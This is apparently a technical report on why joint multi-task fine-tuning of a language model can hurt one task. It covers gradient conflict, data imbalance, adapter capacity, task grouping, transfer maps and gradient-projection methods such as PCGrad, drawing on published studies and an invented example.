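The company can still measure the cosine, but it should treat a negative value only as a reason to run an experiment. If the maths data seems to conflict most with chat, the company can train once on chat and code and once on chat and maths, using the same number of examples each time. If chat performance drops only in the run with maths, the maths data is responsible. Conflict is a plausible cause if, across several such mixtures, the drops are larger where the cosine is lower.

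### One task outweighs the others

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the gradients. If the maths gradient in the example were ten times as long, (20, 0), its cosine with the chat gradient would still be −0.71. But the mean gradient would be (9.5, 0.5), and the same joint step would raise the chat loss by 0.9, where before it had no effect. Even without conflict, a learning rate low enough for the maths gradient could make learning on chat very slow. A task can also outweigh the others because it has more data. If the training mix follows the sizes of the datasets, a task with ten times the examples contributes to ten times as many updates.

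Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, gives an unusually clear case, though not one from language models. A small network takes 21 numbers describing an alloy, mostly its composition, and predicts its electrical resistivity, its hardness, and whether it can form a glass-like solid. There were 52,388 measurements for resistivity but only 800 for hardness and 840 for glass formation. On hardness, a separate network reached an R² (the share of the variation in the test values that the predictions explain) of 0.832, while the standard joint network reached 0.724.

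Kang then trained joint networks on different amounts of resistivity data, keeping the hardness data the same:

| Resistivity examples | Per hardness example | Hardness R² (five seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.830 ± 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 6.25 | 0.866 ± 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 0.845 ± 0.030 |
| 25,000 | 31.25 | 0.756 ± 0.045 |
| 52,388 | 65.5 | 0.668 ± 0.095 |

With up to 10,000 resistivity examples, the joint network is about as good as the separate one or slightly better. At 25,000 it has lost ground, and with all of them it has lost a great deal. Meanwhile, the cosine between the resistivity and hardness gradients averaged −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028. Kang calls this slightly conflicting, but it can't be told apart from zero. (The paper's abstract instead gives angles of 66 to 75 degrees, which correspond to cosines of about 0.26 to 0.41. Those would not be conflicts either.)

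The joint network lost even though Kang had multiplied the hardness loss by 65 to make up for the missing data. The reason is probably noise. Only 560 of the 37,818 training examples were for hardness, so only about 40% of random batches of 32 contain one. Those updates depend heavily on one or two examples whose loss is multiplied by 65, and the other updates include no hardness data. This would also explain why the results vary so much between seeds at the largest size. A later joint run with a multiplier of 10 reached 0.761.

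Gradient projection raised the hardness score from 0.761 to 0.855, which Kang takes as proof of gradient conflict. But the gradient cosines were so close to zero that there was hardly any conflicting part to remove, so the improvement may have come from a side effect, such as a change in how much each task counts. The baseline for separate training is also uncertain, because a hardness network trained from scratch in another of Kang's experiments reached 0.868, as good as the best joint result.

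Different tasks can also produce gradients of unequal length in language models. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) reports this for reinforcement learning but cannot explain it, and leaves open whether supervised fine-tuning has the same problem. The company can check its own run by logging the length of each task's gradient.

Kang's experiment is also a good template for a test. The company keeps its 10,000 chat examples and trains joint models with 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples each of maths and code, using the same number of passes over the chat data each time. If the chat score recovers as the maths and code datasets shrink, their size is part of the problem, and giving chat a larger weight may have the same effect without discarding data.

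Jiang and colleagues distinguish weak negative transfer, where the target task does worse than it would alone at some weights on the other tasks, from strong negative transfer, where it does worse at every positive weight. In their experiments the painting style was a weak case and the doodle style a strong one. With equal weights, 23 of the 30 pairs of styles showed negative transfer, so a single run with default weights is little evidence of whether two tasks can be trained together.

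### Too little shared capacity

A LoRA adapter of rank 8 passes only eight numbers per token through its update to each weight matrix. If maths, code and chat each need different features, eight may be too few for all of them. In that case no optimiser can fix the problem, because the adapted model cannot represent a good solution for all three tasks.

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, makes this precise with information theory. Let X be the input, Z the shared representation that the model computes from it, and Y₁ to Y_T the labels for T tasks. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about a label, in bits. The mutual information I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z) is the number of bits of that uncertainty that Z removes. The total correlation TC is the sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of all the labels together. It is zero if the labels are independent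 and grows as they overlap. The argument then takes four steps:

1. The information about all the tasks, added up, is the sum of the H(Yₜ) minus the sum of the H(Yₜ | Z).
2. By the definition of total correlation, the first sum equals the joint entropy of the labels plus TC. The second equals the joint entropy given Z plus Δ, the total correlation that remains once Z is known.
3. The added-up information is therefore I(Z; Y₁…Y_T) + TC − Δ.
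4. Z comes only from X, so it cannot hold more information about the labels than it holds about X, which is at most the capacity C. Since Δ is never negative, the sum of the I(Z; Yₜ) is at most C + TC.

Suppose the shared representation can hold 2 bits and the model has three yes-or-no tasks with independent, evenly split labels. Solving all three takes 3 bits, so the model can't solve them all perfectly. If two of the tasks always have the same label, TC is 1 bit, the limit rises to 3 bits, and all three can be solved. For unrelated tasks and a fixed capacity, the average information per task can be at most C/T, so it must eventually shrink as tasks are added.

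The limit matters only if the model is near it, and nobody knows the capacity of a real adapter in bits. Khan uses the rank as a stand-in. In one experiment, adapters on BERT, an older language model with frozen weights, learned to detect twelve emotions in short texts, with each emotion as a task. Khan compared one shared adapter with several smaller ones, each for a group of emotions with similar gradients, at the same total rank. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one:

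| Total rank | One shared adapter | Grouped adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.744 | not possible |
| 8 | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 0.804 |
| 32 | 0.682 | 0.813 |

Grouping helped a lot and beat random groups of the same sizes. This shows that sharing one adapter was harmful, but it is weaker evidence that the adapter lacked capacity. If the shared adapter had been too small, raising its rank from 4 to 32 should have helped, but its score got worse. On eight GLUE language tasks, the shared adapter scored 0.712 at rank 2 and 0.715 at rank 64, while separate adapters rose from 0.720 at rank 8 to 0.730 at rank 64. Khan expects a shared adapter to soon stop improving as its rank rises, because the information it carries grows slowly with rank. A curve that is flat from the start fits that expectation, but it would also fit a shared adapter with enough capacity and some other training problem.

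In a more direct check on alloy data, Kang trained the shared layers on resistivity alone, froze them, and then trained only a small output module for hardness. This network scored 0.860 on hardness, against 0.868 for one trained on hardness from scratch, a difference well within chance variation. Features learned for resistivity therefore worked nearly as well for hardness, so it is unlikely that the joint network lost because the two properties could not share its layers.

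To test whether the joint adapter is too small, the company can raise its rank from 8 to 32 and 128, retuning the learning rate each time, and track the training loss on every task. If the losses fall towards those of the specialists, the adapter was too small. If they don't change, but separate adapters with the same total rank do better, some other effect of sharing is the cause.

### Overlap inside a language model

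Whatever the model's size, tasks can also interfere because of which parts of it they use. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, looked for these parts in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much a model's output would change if the signal along one internal connection came from a corrupted input, such as a review with its emotional words masked. For each task, they kept the 400 most important connections and the components that these join, such as attention heads.

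Li and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on one task, such as sentiment classification, and tested it on a different kind of task, such as question answering or English–French translation. Performance on the second task usually fell, and it tended to fall further when the two tasks relied on more of the same components.

To test whether the overlap caused the damage, they froze the shared components and fine-tuned the rest. They did this for nine combinations of tasks with two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B. In all nine, the second task scored higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2.05% to 84.34% in relative terms.

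This is a real intervention, but it measures harm to a task that the model was not trained on. In joint training the model would also train on the second task, which might prevent the damage. Freezing any part of a model also keeps it closer to its pretrained state, so some recovery would be likely even if the frozen parts were chosen at random. Li and colleagues report neither this control nor how much freezing hurt performance on the first task.

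Overlap also cannot explain why the damage is so uneven. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on film-review sentiment reduced its score on one translation dataset by 99%, while fine-tuning on that dataset reduced its sentiment score by 29%. The overlap was about a third in both directions. Producing French presumably depends on abilities that training on one-word answers easily destroys.

### A good fit that generalises badly

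A joint model can match the specialist on the training data but do worse on the test set. In 2024 experiments, Mueller and colleagues checked for this by plotting test score against training loss at every epoch, for separate and joint training. At a given training loss, any difference in test score is a difference in generalisation.

In the simplest case, they split a set of clothing images into two halves of 25,000 and treated each as a task. Training on both halves improved test accuracy on the first, but joint training reduced it when the labels of the second half were shuffled. Both effects appeared while the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value, and lasted until the end of training. The same pattern held for the tasks that gained or lost most in four other benchmarks, including GLUE. Joint runs also tended to finish with a higher training loss, so poor fit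 and poor generalisation can occur together, but the test scores differed long before the runs finished.

It is still unclear why joint training hurts some tasks. Mueller and colleagues checked three properties of training that help explain generalisation in single-task models, including the sharpness of the loss around the final weights. None of them distinguished the tasks that gained from those that lost. On CIFAR-100, joint training gave sharper solutions for every task with a clear change, both those that lost, such as fruit and vegetables (down 8.8 points), and those that gained, such as fish (up 3.5).

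Jiang and colleagues suggest that the results of joint training depend on how far the mixture of training tasks is from the target's test data, which the task weights determine. They measured this distance by how unsure the model was about the target's test images. For the painting style, a small weight on the other styles made the model more confident and more accurate, and a larger weight reversed both effects. For doodles, any weight on the other styles lowered both confidence and accuracy. The evidence is suggestive, but a model that is worse at a task is usually also less confident, so this measure would partly track accuracy whatever the distance.

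The same thing could happen to the company if maths and code data pulled the joint model's replies towards terse, technical answers. The chat training loss might look fine while new customers get replies in the wrong style. The company can test this by plotting validation score against chat training loss for the joint model and the specialist, then retraining the joint model with less weight on maths and code. If the joint model's curve moves up towards the specialist's, the data mixture was the cause.

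The company should also read some of the joint model's mistakes. If it answers a chat message with code, the inputs may not show which task they belong to, as in the T5 runs without task markers. Adding a short marker to each input takes much less compute than any of the training experiments.

Several causes can act at once, so a change that recovers 2 of the 4 missing points explains only half of the loss.

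| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The chat training loss is still falling when the joint run stops | Too little training | Train for longer |
| The chat training loss levels off too high, and the chat gradient has a clearly negative cosine with another task's | Gradient conflict | Swap that task for an equal amount of other data, and check over several mixtures whether lower cosines go with larger losses |
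| The task with the least data or the shortest gradients loses most | Imbalance | Keep its data fixed and shrink the other datasets, then try larger weights on it |
| Several tasks fit their training data worse, and adding tasks makes it worse | Too little shared capacity | Raise the adapter's rank, then compare with separate adapters of the same total rank |
| The training loss matches the specialist's, but the test score is lower | Worse generalisation | Compare test scores at equal training loss, then lower the other tasks' weights |
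| The model answers one task in the manner of another | Inputs that don't identify the task | Add a task marker to every input |

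## Choosing which tasks to train together

If the tests show that maths data lowers the joint model's chat score, the company can stop mixing the two. It could train maths and code together and use the specialist model for chat, or train chat with code alone. Choosing among these options means searching over subsets of the tasks.

With n tasks there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and each one is a possible training run. Three tasks give seven subsets, and the company has already trained four of them, the three specialists and the joint model. Only the pairs are missing. In the earlier invented example, the specialists scored 80 on maths, 60 on code and 50 on chat, and the joint model scored 84, 61 and 43. Suppose the pairs score as follows:

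| Training data | Maths | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and code | 85 | 62 | |
| Maths and chat | 81 | | 44 |
| Code and chat | | 60 | 52 |

If the company can maintain two models, it should train one on maths and code and the other on code and chat, and send code requests to the first. The three scores then add up to 199, against 190 for the specialists and 188 for the joint model. The second model never answers code requests, but training on code improves its chat. As with checkpoints, the company should make this choice on validation data, because the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

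The compute needed for the search grows quickly. Siboni and Rostami looked for the best training data for one target task among seven possible sources, which gives 127 subsets. One of their runs on a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 0.9 GPU-hours, so trying every subset once would take about 116 GPU-hours. That is feasible, but each extra source roughly doubles the total, and twenty sources have more than a million subsets.

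### Estimating good groups

Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, studied five computer-vision tasks on images of building interiors, such as estimating depth and finding edges. They trained 31 networks, one for each possible subset of the tasks, plus five half-size networks for single tasks. They then searched for the combination of networks with the lowest total loss within a limit on computation. In all four experimental settings, the best combination beat both a single network for all five tasks and five separate networks.

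Training some pairs of tasks together helped one task and hurt the other. In one pair, the tasks were to label the type of object at each pixel and to predict which way each surface faces. Training small networks on both improved the object labels by 8.5% and worsened the surface predictions by 11.3%, compared with two separate networks of half the size. The pairwise effects in a small network had almost no correlation (0.08) with those in a larger one.

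Standley and colleagues also tried two shortcuts. First, they stopped every run early, which cut the training time about twentyfold, but the early losses correlated only moderately (0.49) with the final ones. Second, they trained only single tasks and pairs, and predicted a task's loss in a larger group by averaging its losses in the pairs. The resulting groups were almost as good as those from the full search, but with five tasks this saved only 45% of the training time.

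Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, reduced the search to a single joint run. At regular points in training, their method tries a step on one task's gradient alone, records how every other task's loss changes, and undoes the step. The affinity of task i on task j is:

affinity of i on j = 1 − (j's loss after the step on i) / (j's loss before the step)

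A positive affinity means that training on task i lowers task j's loss. The method averages the affinities over the training run and groups tasks with high affinities for each other.

In the two-weight example of gradient conflict, a step down the maths gradient raised the chat loss by about 0.2. If the chat loss was 2.0 before the step, the affinity of maths on chat is 1 − 2.2/2.0, or −0.1. A step down the chat gradient also raises the maths loss by about 0.2, because both changes equal the learning rate times the same inner product. If the maths loss was 0.5, the affinity of chat on maths is −0.4. The two affinities differ in size, but their signs match, as they always do for small steps of plain gradient descent. Averaged affinities can have opposite signs only if the inner product changes sign during training, so the method is poorly suited to finding pairs in which one task helps the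 other but is hurt by it.

On the same collection of images, groups chosen by affinity had a total test loss 10.0% lower than one network trained on all the tasks, but only 1.5% lower than separate networks. Finding these groups was 11.6 times faster than with the pairwise shortcut. Fifty and colleagues also trained a network on each of the 511 subsets of nine face-recognition tasks, such as detecting facial attributes. Doubling the learning rate changed which groups were best, and using the groups that were best at the doubled rate lowered accuracy by 1 to 3% at the normal rate.

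*It's a Match!* (Azorin, Gallo and colleagues, 2023) tested six scores that take little compute, including this affinity and the gradient cosine, against the measured gains from training pairs of vision tasks together. The scores did not correlate well with the gains, though some were more informative than others. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026) therefore uses a gradient score only as a first estimate. It averages the pairwise scores within a group, which ignores interactions among three or more tasks, and then fits a correction on a limited number of jointly trained groups. The corrected score predicts gains better than earlier methods, but it still requires some joint training.

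### Gradient scores and shared examples

Comparing gradients is harder when the tasks come from different datasets. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* defines the overlap between two tasks as:

overlap = (examples with labels for both tasks) / (examples with a label for at least one)

If two tasks have 10,000 examples each and share 4,000, their overlap is 4,000/16,000, or 25%.

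The experimenters compared the gradient cosines of pairs of molecular tasks with the correlations between the tasks' labels, at several levels of overlap between the tasks. The two measures correlated at 0.79 with full overlap, 0.70 at 50% overlap, 0.53 at 40%, 0.25 at 30% and 0.15 at 10%. The experimenters recommend an overlap of at least 40%. On a toxicity dataset with full overlap, the cosines also predicted the measured benefit of joint training fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 over 66 pairs.

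About half of the decline comes from using label correlations as the measure, since they are unreliable when two tasks share few compounds. All the evidence comes from molecular data, so the threshold may differ for text.

The company's three datasets have no overlap, so by this rule their gradient cosines can't show whether maths and chat are incompatible skills. The cosines still indicate how the maths data is affecting chat at one point in training.

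### Measuring the effect of each source

Siboni and Rostami give the most detailed account for language models. They asked which other tasks should supply the training data for a given target task, and used 751 fine-tuning runs on five sizes of Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

They used GPT-5-mini, a language model, to turn passages from 110 papers on how the brain controls movement into eight types of exercise: filling in blanks, multiple choice with one answer, multiple choice with several answers, matching terms, definitions, causal explanations, critiques of a study's methods, and multi-hop questions, whose answers combine two pieces of evidence. Since all eight types come from the same papers, they differ mainly in the task, not the subject matter.

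Each run used exactly 6,000 training examples, split equally among the chosen sources, and none from the target task. For multi-hop questions, this gave 53 different mixtures per large model. Siboni and Rostami then fitted a linear model to the scores on each target T:

y_T(M) = μ_T + Σ_S β_{S→T} z_S + ε

Here y_T(M) is the accuracy on T after training on mixture M, and μ_T is a constant. The indicator z_S is 1 if source S is in the mixture and 0 otherwise, β_{S→T} is the effect of S on T, and ε is the error. The full set of effects is called the transfer map.

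The formula ignores interactions between sources, but it predicted accuracy well for unseen mixtures. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it explained 77% of the variation in accuracy within each target, while the number of sources explained only 11%.

The β's need some care, because the z's always add up to the number of sources in the mixture. Suppose one model has effects of 3, 1 and −1 for three sources. Another model with effects of 2, 0 and −2, plus 1 point for each source in the mixture, predicts the same accuracy for every mixture, so no amount of data can distinguish the two.

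Siboni and Rostami therefore subtract the mean effect for each target, which gives centred effects of 2, 0 and −2 under both models. A centred effect is the change in the target's accuracy, in percentage points, when a source replaces an average source. These are the centred effects into and out of multi-hop questions for the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Other task | Its effect on multi-hop questions | Effect of multi-hop questions on it |
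|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +5.3 | −1.2 |
| Causal explanations | +2.6 | +10.7 |
| Filling in blanks | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Matching terms | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Critiques | −9.7 | −3.9 |

Definitions and multi-hop questions use the same material, but training on one helps the other in only one direction. Compared with an average source, definitions raise multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points, while multi-hop data lowers accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. The uncentred effects, which predict the change from adding a task's data to a mixture without increasing the total number of examples, are about +5.1 points for definitions on multi-hop questions and −1.9 for the reverse.

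Such clear reversals occurred in only 3 of the 28 task pairs for this model and 4 for the Mistral model. In about half of the pairs, the effects in the two directions differed reliably, mostly in size. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) also found strongly asymmetric gains when fine-tuning adapters on one task in one language and testing them on others. Some targets consistently gained more than the rest.

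Critiques were the worst source for multi-hop questions in both large models and at every size of Qwen3, though Siboni and Rostami don't know why. To pick a mixture, they keep every source with a positive uncentred effect, which for multi-hop questions excludes critiques and both types of multiple choice. The untuned 32-billion-parameter model answered 20% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Training on all seven sources raised this to 22%, and training on the four remaining sources, with the same total of 6,000 examples, raised it to 34%.

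Siboni and Rostami predicted a gain of 9.9 points before training the test models, and the average gain over three seeds was 11.9. Nearly all of the predicted gain came from dropping critiques, since the effects of multiple choice were close to zero. They made eight such predictions for different models, corpora and targets. The average error was 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 for a forecast of no change. In two cases they predicted a small gain but measured a small loss, within the noise.

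The measurements don't have to take much compute. Effects estimated from 24 randomly chosen runs, which took about 22 GPU-hours at 32 billion parameters, recovered 96% of the gain from the full set. Mixtures chosen with the largest model also beat the equal mix in 11 of 12 tests on smaller models. In the vision results, by contrast, pairwise effects changed completely with network size, perhaps because those networks were trained from scratch while the language models were already pretrained. The effects were quite different on a second corpus, cancer-research abstracts with much less training data, so a company with new data would have to measure them again.

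### Why similarity and task counts mislead

A common shortcut is to train on the tasks that most resemble the target. But similarity scores are symmetric, so if the company applies one cut-off to every target, it has to either use definitions and multi-hop questions as sources for each other or keep them separate. Using them for each other lowers accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points, while keeping them separate forgoes a gain of about 5.1 points on multi-hop questions.

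Ranking the sources separately for each target avoids the shared cut-off, but it still measures how similar the sources are to the target rather than how much they help. Siboni and Rostami tested such a ranking, which compared the exercises' average embeddings from a small language model. Mixtures chosen this way scored 3.1 to 9.7 points below the transfer map's on multi-hop questions and critiques. When they used the ranking to pick five sources for multi-hop questions instead of four, the selection included critiques, and the gap on the 32-billion-parameter model grew from 3.1 to 12.9 points.

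Another ranking ordered sources by the effect each had when it was the only source, which takes one run per source. It stayed within 2.7 points of the map on the neuroscience tasks. The similarity ranking's main weakness is therefore probably that it doesn't measure effects, and asymmetry is a further problem. The single-source ranking also depends on choosing well how many sources to keep. In one test with Mistral, keeping five instead of three put it 8.4 points behind the map. These comparisons use one run per mixture, so the smaller differences could be noise.

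The other shortcut, adding every available task because scores usually rise with the number of tasks, can include tasks that lower accuracy. In the linear model, a straight line fitted to accuracy against the number of tasks has a slope equal to a weighted average of the individual effects. If the effects are 3, 1 and −1, and each task appears equally often at every mixture size, accuracy rises by an average of one point per added task. Yet the best mixture leaves out the third task, gaining 4 points over the constant, while the mixture of all three gains 3.

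In the real data, accuracy on causal explanations rose from 21% with one source to 36% with six, while accuracy on definitions fell from 32% to 29%. *SMART* (2024) reports a related pattern for instruction tuning. When the most representative tasks are added first, performance peaks after a few tasks and then declines as more are added.

With hundreds of tasks, there are too many possible mixtures to train even a small fraction of them. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) instead uses models fine-tuned on single tasks to compute mixing proportions for 309 instruction-tuning tasks, and the resulting mixture includes 206 of them. This avoids searching over subsets of tasks, but the result depends on how well the affinities estimated from single-task models reflect training on many tasks at once.

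### When the target has its own data

The transfer map doesn't give joint gaps because every run withheld the target's own data, whereas the company would train on its 10,000 chat examples. Definitions might help a model with no multi-hop examples but add nothing once it has plenty. The multi-hop gain from 22% to 34% is also a gain over a poor mixture, and Siboni and Rostami did not compare the result with a multi-hop specialist.

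Part of the gain may come from more training on the useful sources, because the total was fixed at 6,000 examples and dropping three of seven sources raised the number per remaining source from about 857 to 1,500. An automatic rule scored the open answers by their similarity to references written by GPT-5-mini, and answer length affected the result. The chosen mixtures were also specific to one target. On the other tasks, models trained on them scored an average of 2.4 points lower than models trained on the equal mix, which matters to a company that wants one model for all its tasks.

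The company can adapt the method by putting the same 10,000 chat examples into every run and adding maths data, code data or both. The constant μ is then the chat specialist's score, and each effect is a joint gap with matched chat data. This requires no runs beyond the seven subsets. In the invented example, chat scores 50 alone, 44 with maths and 52 with code, so the effects are −6 and +2. The linear model predicts 46 for all three tasks together, but the actual score is 43. The 3-point difference is an interaction that can't be detected from the pairs alone.

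Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, compared 51 mixtures of programming, maths, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing, testing on the same kinds of tasks they trained on. Programming and maths helped each other, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other. Training on one or two tasks worked best with small datasets, and some three-task mixtures did best with larger ones.

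The data-size result seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, who found that mixing helped most when data was scarce. But Jung and Jung varied the mixture within a given data budget, so each extra task left less data for the others, while Dong and colleagues kept the amount per task the same. Siboni and Rostami add that the best number of tasks could grow with the budget simply because the average task's effect changes.

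Wu (2026), in *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping*, tested whether measuring effects one source at a time can show which tasks should share an adapter. The seven sources, covering five branches of maths and two kinds of programming, had to share four adapters on a 2-billion-parameter model. For each source, Wu trained a fresh adapter on that source alone and measured how accuracy changed on all seven. Wu used a linear model of these effects to group the sources, and compared this grouping with one based on subject labels, which paired the two calculus sources, the two algebra sources and the two programming sources.

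The adapters grouped by measured effects averaged 47.9%, and those grouped by subject averaged 50.4%, although the linear model had predicted a 2-point advantage for the measured grouping. Spreading every source evenly over the four adapters, without using any information, scored 47.8%.

Wu trained each grouping only once and can't attribute the shortfall to one cause. The measurements were noisy, with 80 test problems per source, and no individual effect was significant in both repetitions after correction for multiple tests. Wu also took the measurements on fresh adapters training on one source, while the final adapters started partly trained and learned from several sources at once. Standley and colleagues had found the same mismatch in vision, where how well training on one task prepared a network for another was unrelated to how well the two trained together.

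## Repairing a joint training run

A company that can't maintain two models has to make the joint run work. The easiest remedy is to change how much each task counts, which means adjusting one setting. Changing how training combines the gradients takes extra time, and often extra memory, at every step. Giving tasks their own parameters also changes what the company has to deploy.

### Changing how much each task counts

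The obvious way to fix a weak chat score is to increase w₃, the weight on the chat loss. The company can multiply the chat loss by a larger number or sample chat examples more often, and both give the same gradient on average.

Using a loss multiplier and drawing examples more often still have different effects. A large multiplier lets a few examples cause very large updates, as with Kang's hardness data. Drawing chat examples more often avoids this but repeats them. If half of a 30,000-example run is chat, the model sees each of the 10,000 chat examples 1.5 times on average and each maths example only 0.75 times, so it may overfit chat and learn too little maths.

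The specialists in the invented example scored 80 on maths, 60 on code and 50 on chat. Suppose that the company accepts a loss of up to 3 points on any task, so the joint model needs at least 77, 57 and 47, and that it tries three chat weights, with maths and code sharing the rest equally:

| Chat weight | Maths | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 84 | 61 | 43 |
| 1/2 | 82 | 60 | 45 |
| 2/3 | 76 | 55 | 48 |

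No row meets all three minimums. As the chat weight approaches 1, the joint model becomes the chat specialist, so a large enough weight always repairs chat. Sweeping the weight shows how much performance the other tasks lose.

A sweep takes many training runs when every weight can vary. In steps of 0.1, three positive weights that add up to one have 36 possible combinations. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* tested a shortcut, drawing more examples from the tasks with the longest gradients. The gradient for simple arithmetic was up to about 5.7 times as long as the one for harder maths (33 times in squared length). But the model had little left to learn about arithmetic, and in five of six comparisons the shortcut gave a lower average score than equal sampling. The biggest drop was from 69.7 to 66.0. *AutoScale* (2025) instead compares gradient measurements from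 training runs with good and bad fixed weights to learn what the good ones have in common.

### Changing the combined gradient

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed the best-known way of altering the gradients themselves. Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), removes from each task's gradient the part that works against another task. With the maths gradient g₁ = (2, 0) and the chat gradient g₂ = (−1, 1), one step goes like this:

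1. Compute the two gradients separately and take their inner product, which is −2. It is negative, so the gradients conflict. Otherwise PCGrad would leave both unchanged.
2. Subtract from the maths gradient its component along the chat gradient: g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1).
3. Do the same to the chat gradient, using the original maths gradient: g₂ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (−1, 1) + ½ (2, 0) = (0, 1).
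4. Add the results to get (1, 2), and step in the opposite direction.

Without projection, the gradients add up to (1, 1), and a step at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the maths loss by about 0.2 but doesn't change the chat loss to first order. With projection, the sum has an inner product of 2 with the maths gradient and 1 with the chat gradient, so a step at the same learning rate lowers the maths loss by about 0.2 and the chat loss by about 0.1.

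Part of this gain comes from taking a longer step, since the projected sum has length √5 instead of √2. If the company shrinks the projected step to the length of the plain one, the maths loss falls by about 0.13 and the chat loss by about 0.06, so projection has moved some progress from maths to chat.

The projected direction (1, 2) equals 1.5 g₁ + 2 g₂, so this step is an ordinary joint training step with more weight on chat. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the tasks, with weights that change from step to step. In this example, if the weights sum to 1, any fixed chat weight between 1/2 and 2/3 would also lower both losses. Only experiments can show whether changing the weights at every step works better than choosing good fixed ones.

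Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients does damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss has high curvature, a combination they call the "tragic triad". A step then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than the gradients predict. Conflict alone is not necessarily harmful, since the average gradient is still the right direction for lowering the average loss. The paper proves that, when all three conditions are strong enough and the learning rate is large enough, one PCGrad step reaches a total loss at least as low as an ordinary step does. The two gradients above are too similar in length for the theorem to apply. If the maths gradient were (20, 0), the length condition would hold.

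With three or more tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others in random order, which can affect the result. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to analyse. It proposes CAGrad, which searches near the average gradient for the direction that gives the least-improved task the largest improvement. An older method, MGDA, uses the shortest weighted average of the task gradients. For the two gradients above, that is 0.4 g₁ + 0.6 g₂ = (0.2, 0.6), which lowers both losses at the same rate.

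### The case against special optimisers

Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad learned all ten tasks in a simulated robot-arm benchmark, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half. With fifty tasks, PCGrad learned about 70%, and ordinary joint training again learned fewer than half.

Two papers at the same 2022 conference disputed such results. Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad, MGDA and several other special optimisers with the simplest alternative, adding the task losses with equal weights. They tested them on two small image benchmarks, Multi-MNIST (recognising two overlapping digits) and CelebA (40 attributes of faces), on Cityscapes (labelling street scenes and estimating depth), and on the same robot-arm tasks.

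They gave every method the same network, tuned the strength of the penalty on large weights separately for each method on CelebA, and picked checkpoints on validation data before scoring them on test data. Several earlier papers had reported validation scores, which favour methods whose best checkpoint scored well by chance. No special optimiser consistently beat simply summing the task losses on any benchmark, and the confidence intervals mostly overlapped.

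Kurin and colleagues stabilised training on the robot-arm tasks with a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large weights and a different way of rescaling the rewards. Training on the plain sum of the task losses then matched PCGrad on ten tasks. On fifty tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but not significantly. Each run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. On CelebA, where PCGrad computes 40 separate gradients per step, it was about 35 times slower than the plain sum.

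They suggest that special optimisers work partly as regularisers, which reduce overfitting. When they removed the other protections against overfitting on CelebA, the special optimisers delayed it much as a penalty on large weights does. If this is right, a company can get most of the benefit by stopping training earlier. They present the explanation as partial, and they ran limited grids of settings, so some methods might improve with more tuning.

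Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion by varying the task weights. They trained models to translate from English into French and one other language, changing the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, and the resulting losses formed a trade-off curve. They then trained with five multi-task optimisers, using the same batch size and number of steps and tuning the learning rate for each method.

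For French with Chinese, all the special optimisers fell on the curve traced by the weighted sums. In most runs, the task weights implied by methods such as PCGrad barely changed during training. The results for French with German were similar. The weighted sum beat the special optimisers for French with Romanian, which has only 610,000 examples to French's 41 million. Weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test loss on both languages, while the special optimisers ended up near equal weights and did significantly worse.

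On Cityscapes, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient even though one loss was about ten times the other, but Xin and colleagues got most of their best models with less than 0.2 of the weight on the larger loss. This is a reason for the company to sweep the weights instead of relying on equal ones.

Xin and colleagues also explain how earlier papers could have reported gains that vanished on retesting. Many studies try only three widely spaced learning rates. In the translation experiments, shifting such a grid changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. On CelebA, published error rates for the plain sum range from 8.7% to 10.0%. In their own tuned comparison, all the methods fell between 9.1% and 9.5%, and the best one drew its task weights at random.

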